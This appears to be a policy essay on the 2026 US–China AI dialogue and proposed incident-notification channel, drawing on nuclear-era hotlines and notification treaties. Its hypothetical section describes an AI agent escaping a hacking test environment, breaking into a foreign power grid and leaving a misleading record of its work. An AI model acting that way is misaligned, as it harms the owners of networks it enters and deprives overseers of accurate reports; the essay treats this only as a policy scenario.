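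The US and Chinese governments announced the result in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both versions. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agree on establishing an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments agreed to set up the channel for incidents, but neither defined what counts as an incident.

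The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Beijing kept calling it AI. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, while many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than people, so "SI incidents" could refer to a very small category or a very large one.

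It is also unclear how far the channel covers military AI. The dialogue began within the trade talks, and Bessent's department led the American side. China's foreign ministry separately listed a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI-enabled drone crossed a border by mistake, either arrangement might apply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had argued in May that military AI was the easiest subject for talks to make progress on, since both countries want to avoid unintended escalation.

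### The November meeting

Bessent expected that in November the two sides would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

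The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

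The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a military pledge, so the public evidence for one comes from the American side.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The presidents discussed AI in November, which would satisfy a loose reading of both September texts. But neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any progress on the channel. Officials may have met without announcing it.

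Bessent also gave two versions of the military pledge, one that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" and another that AI would not act alone in "major military actions". The first would require human involvement even when a defensive gun has two seconds to stop a missile, while the second would let each country decide what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but much clearer commitment.

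Like the firing rule for the hypothetical fleet of 600 drones, this pledge depends little on what private developers know, but a rival could hardly check whether it was being kept.

### Confidence-building rather than arms control

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They might make an accidental conflict less likely, but they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

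She is right about the terms of the agreements. They require no declarations and provide for no inspections, so there is no verification for the domestic knowledge gap to undermine. But the gap can still make the agreements useless in practice if the government that should send a warning does not know it has anything to report.

The press has compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed to install it in June 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. It proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. He could explain the flights quickly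 because the aircraft belonged to his own navy.

A hotline does not oblige anyone to use it or to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Later agreements required each superpower to notify the other of certain events. Under a 1971 agreement, they had to report at once any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. These agreements made it less likely that one side would mistake a test for an attack, though they did not reduce either side's arsenal. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the 1988 notices, so it evidently still saw some value in them.

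The Chernobyl disaster is a closer precedent for an AI accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the plant's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. It delayed partly because it had received false information and partly because it was reluctant to publish what it did know. Later that year governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. State ownership of the plant had not ensured that the government got an accurate report.

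### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an American company leaves an AI agent running over a weekend to test how well it can hack. On Saturday the agent escapes the test environment, as several companies' agents did in 2026, and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company.

On Monday an engineer notices unusual traffic to a rented server in Singapore. She cannot see that the agent went from there to China. The agent's record of its work may be incomplete or misleading, so her team needs until Thursday to work out what happened. By then five days have passed, and nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

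The company has to decide whether to tell the government. No federal law requires it to, and California's law probably does not apply, because nobody has been hurt. The company's lawyers may worry about lawsuits, and its managers may think the problem is over. Suppose the company still calls a federal official the following Monday, nine days after the break-in.

The official has to find out who sends the alert. The company's usual contact is CAISI, in the Commerce Department, but the Treasury negotiated the channel. Someone also has to ask the intelligence agencies whether they are inside the same Chinese network. Otherwise, an official who writes "this was not us" could unknowingly give a false assurance. The agencies may refuse to answer, or may object to telling China anything about the weakness the agent used. If the model is under confidential review, the government may also need the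 company's permission to describe it. These steps could easily take three days.

The message therefore reaches Beijing on the twelfth day. By then several people have summarised it, and the engineer's "we have found no other copies of the agent" may have become "there are no other copies". Chinese officials still have to get the warning to the electricity company and their own cyber forces, and that step can fail too. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile.

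China may also discover the break-in before the alert arrives. If its defenders have a 20 per cent chance of finding the agent on each day, the chance that they find it within 12 days is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93.

If the alert took only three days, the chance would be 49 per cent. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid has to decide whether a company, a criminal or a foreign military is responsible. If it complains to Washington before it receives an explanation, the explanation will look like an excuse.

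An alert from Beijing to Washington could be delayed for different reasons. Beijing can compel a Chinese company to answer questions, but only once officials know to ask, as the Log4j case showed. And if a criminal in a third country attacked an American hospital using a Chinese model that anyone can download, the developer would have no record of the attack and Beijing would have nothing to report. Bessent has complained about attackers' use of "dangerous" Chinese models, so Washington may well want the channel to cover such cases.

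EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Comparing the channel with the 1988 missile agreement shows how much the two governments have left open, at least in public.

| | Missile launches, 1988 agreement | AI incidents, early December 2026 |
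|---|---|---|
| What requires a notice | Any launch of a land- or submarine-based long-range missile | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| When | At least 24 hours before | Promptly |
| What the notice contains | Planned date, launch area and impact area | Not announced |
| Who handles it | A permanent centre in each capital | Not announced |
| Who knows first | The government | Often a company |

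An agreement between governments could fill in the first four rows, but the last row requires domestic law. Congress could require companies to tell one named office within, say, 24 hours of discovering that their software had entered someone else's network without permission, even if they did not yet know whose network it was. The office could send a short first warning and correct it later. This would be much easier for companies than declaring every model they have, since they would report only events they had already noticed. Because the deadline would run from discovery, it would not help with an agent that nobody had caught.

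### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, whose NIPP paper objects to counting and capping AI, oppose going further and expect China to cheat. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address the pace of AI development. In response to the general worry about trust, it argued that an agreement needs "mutual self-interest", not "mutual trust".

That reply is correct but incomplete. Verification is meant for countries that distrust each other, and Coe and Vaynman's model relies on self-interest too. But self-interest can favour cheating, and a secret AI model is harder to detect than a missile. Russia's banned cruise missile shows that detecting a violation may not end it. Dodge and Hochberg therefore have a good case against a limit on AI that the United States would obey but could not verify.

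Their case against the incident channel would be weaker. If China hid an incident, the United States would be no worse informed than before the channel existed, unless it had begun to assume that no alert meant no incident. The United States might give away more information than it got, but it could limit its alerts to what China needs to protect itself. The channel also doesn't require counting or capping models. If AI is too general to count, notification and rules on conduct are more promising than limits on models.

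### Does an agreement require parity?

Others argue that rivals limit arms only when they are roughly equal, because otherwise the stronger country wants to keep its lead and the weaker one does not want to make its inferiority permanent. Daley takes a version of this seriously, noting that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity. The American government talks as if it expects to stay ahead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China's chips were probably "many years behind".

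History only partly supports the parity argument. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. It held for more than a decade, but Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The first SALT agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers while the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, so the two sides could accept a bargain without being equal in everything. A similar bargain might be possible in AI if one country led in models and the other in, for example, drones or electricity supply. But the two countries would find it hard to agree on what a lead in models was worth, particularly if the strongest models were secret.

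Parity matters much less for warnings. When the superpowers set up their hotline in 1963, the United States had several times as many long-range nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the hotline did not require the weaker side to accept its position as permanent. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, since a company in the leading country can lose control of an agent as easily as one in the country behind.

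### Should the experts start first?

Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between technical experts, which could begin before the two governments have agreed on any limits. Verification methods take years to develop, so if experts wait for a political agreement, there may be no way to check it. An early exchange would also show which proposals are technically unworkable. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a modest start.

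The nuclear test ban talks showed that experts from rival states can agree quickly on how to monitor a ban, but also that new evidence can soon undermine their findings. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on a network of about 170 land stations, plus ships, that could monitor a ban. Formal negotiations opened that October. American scientists then analysed new underground explosions and concluded that the network would miss more small tests than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the earlier findings, and the two sides ended up arguing about the technical report as well. New evidence would undermine the findings of an AI exchange more often because the technology changes faster. The experts could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start to revise their findings at regular intervals.

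Private ownership also affects who can attend. The American scientists in Geneva could draw on their government's own test data, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for companies. These companies have trade secrets to protect and may compete with the Chinese developers at the talks, and their employees might need export licences to discuss technical details. If the US government sent only its own officials, they might be unable to answer the most useful questions.

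The experts could begin with an exercise in which a fictional agent escapes from a fictional company. Each country would ask a real developer to report the escape, then time how long the report takes to get from an engineer to the other country's government. The exercise would require no weights, test results or list of models, and it would give both governments a first measurement of how quickly news from a company reaches them.
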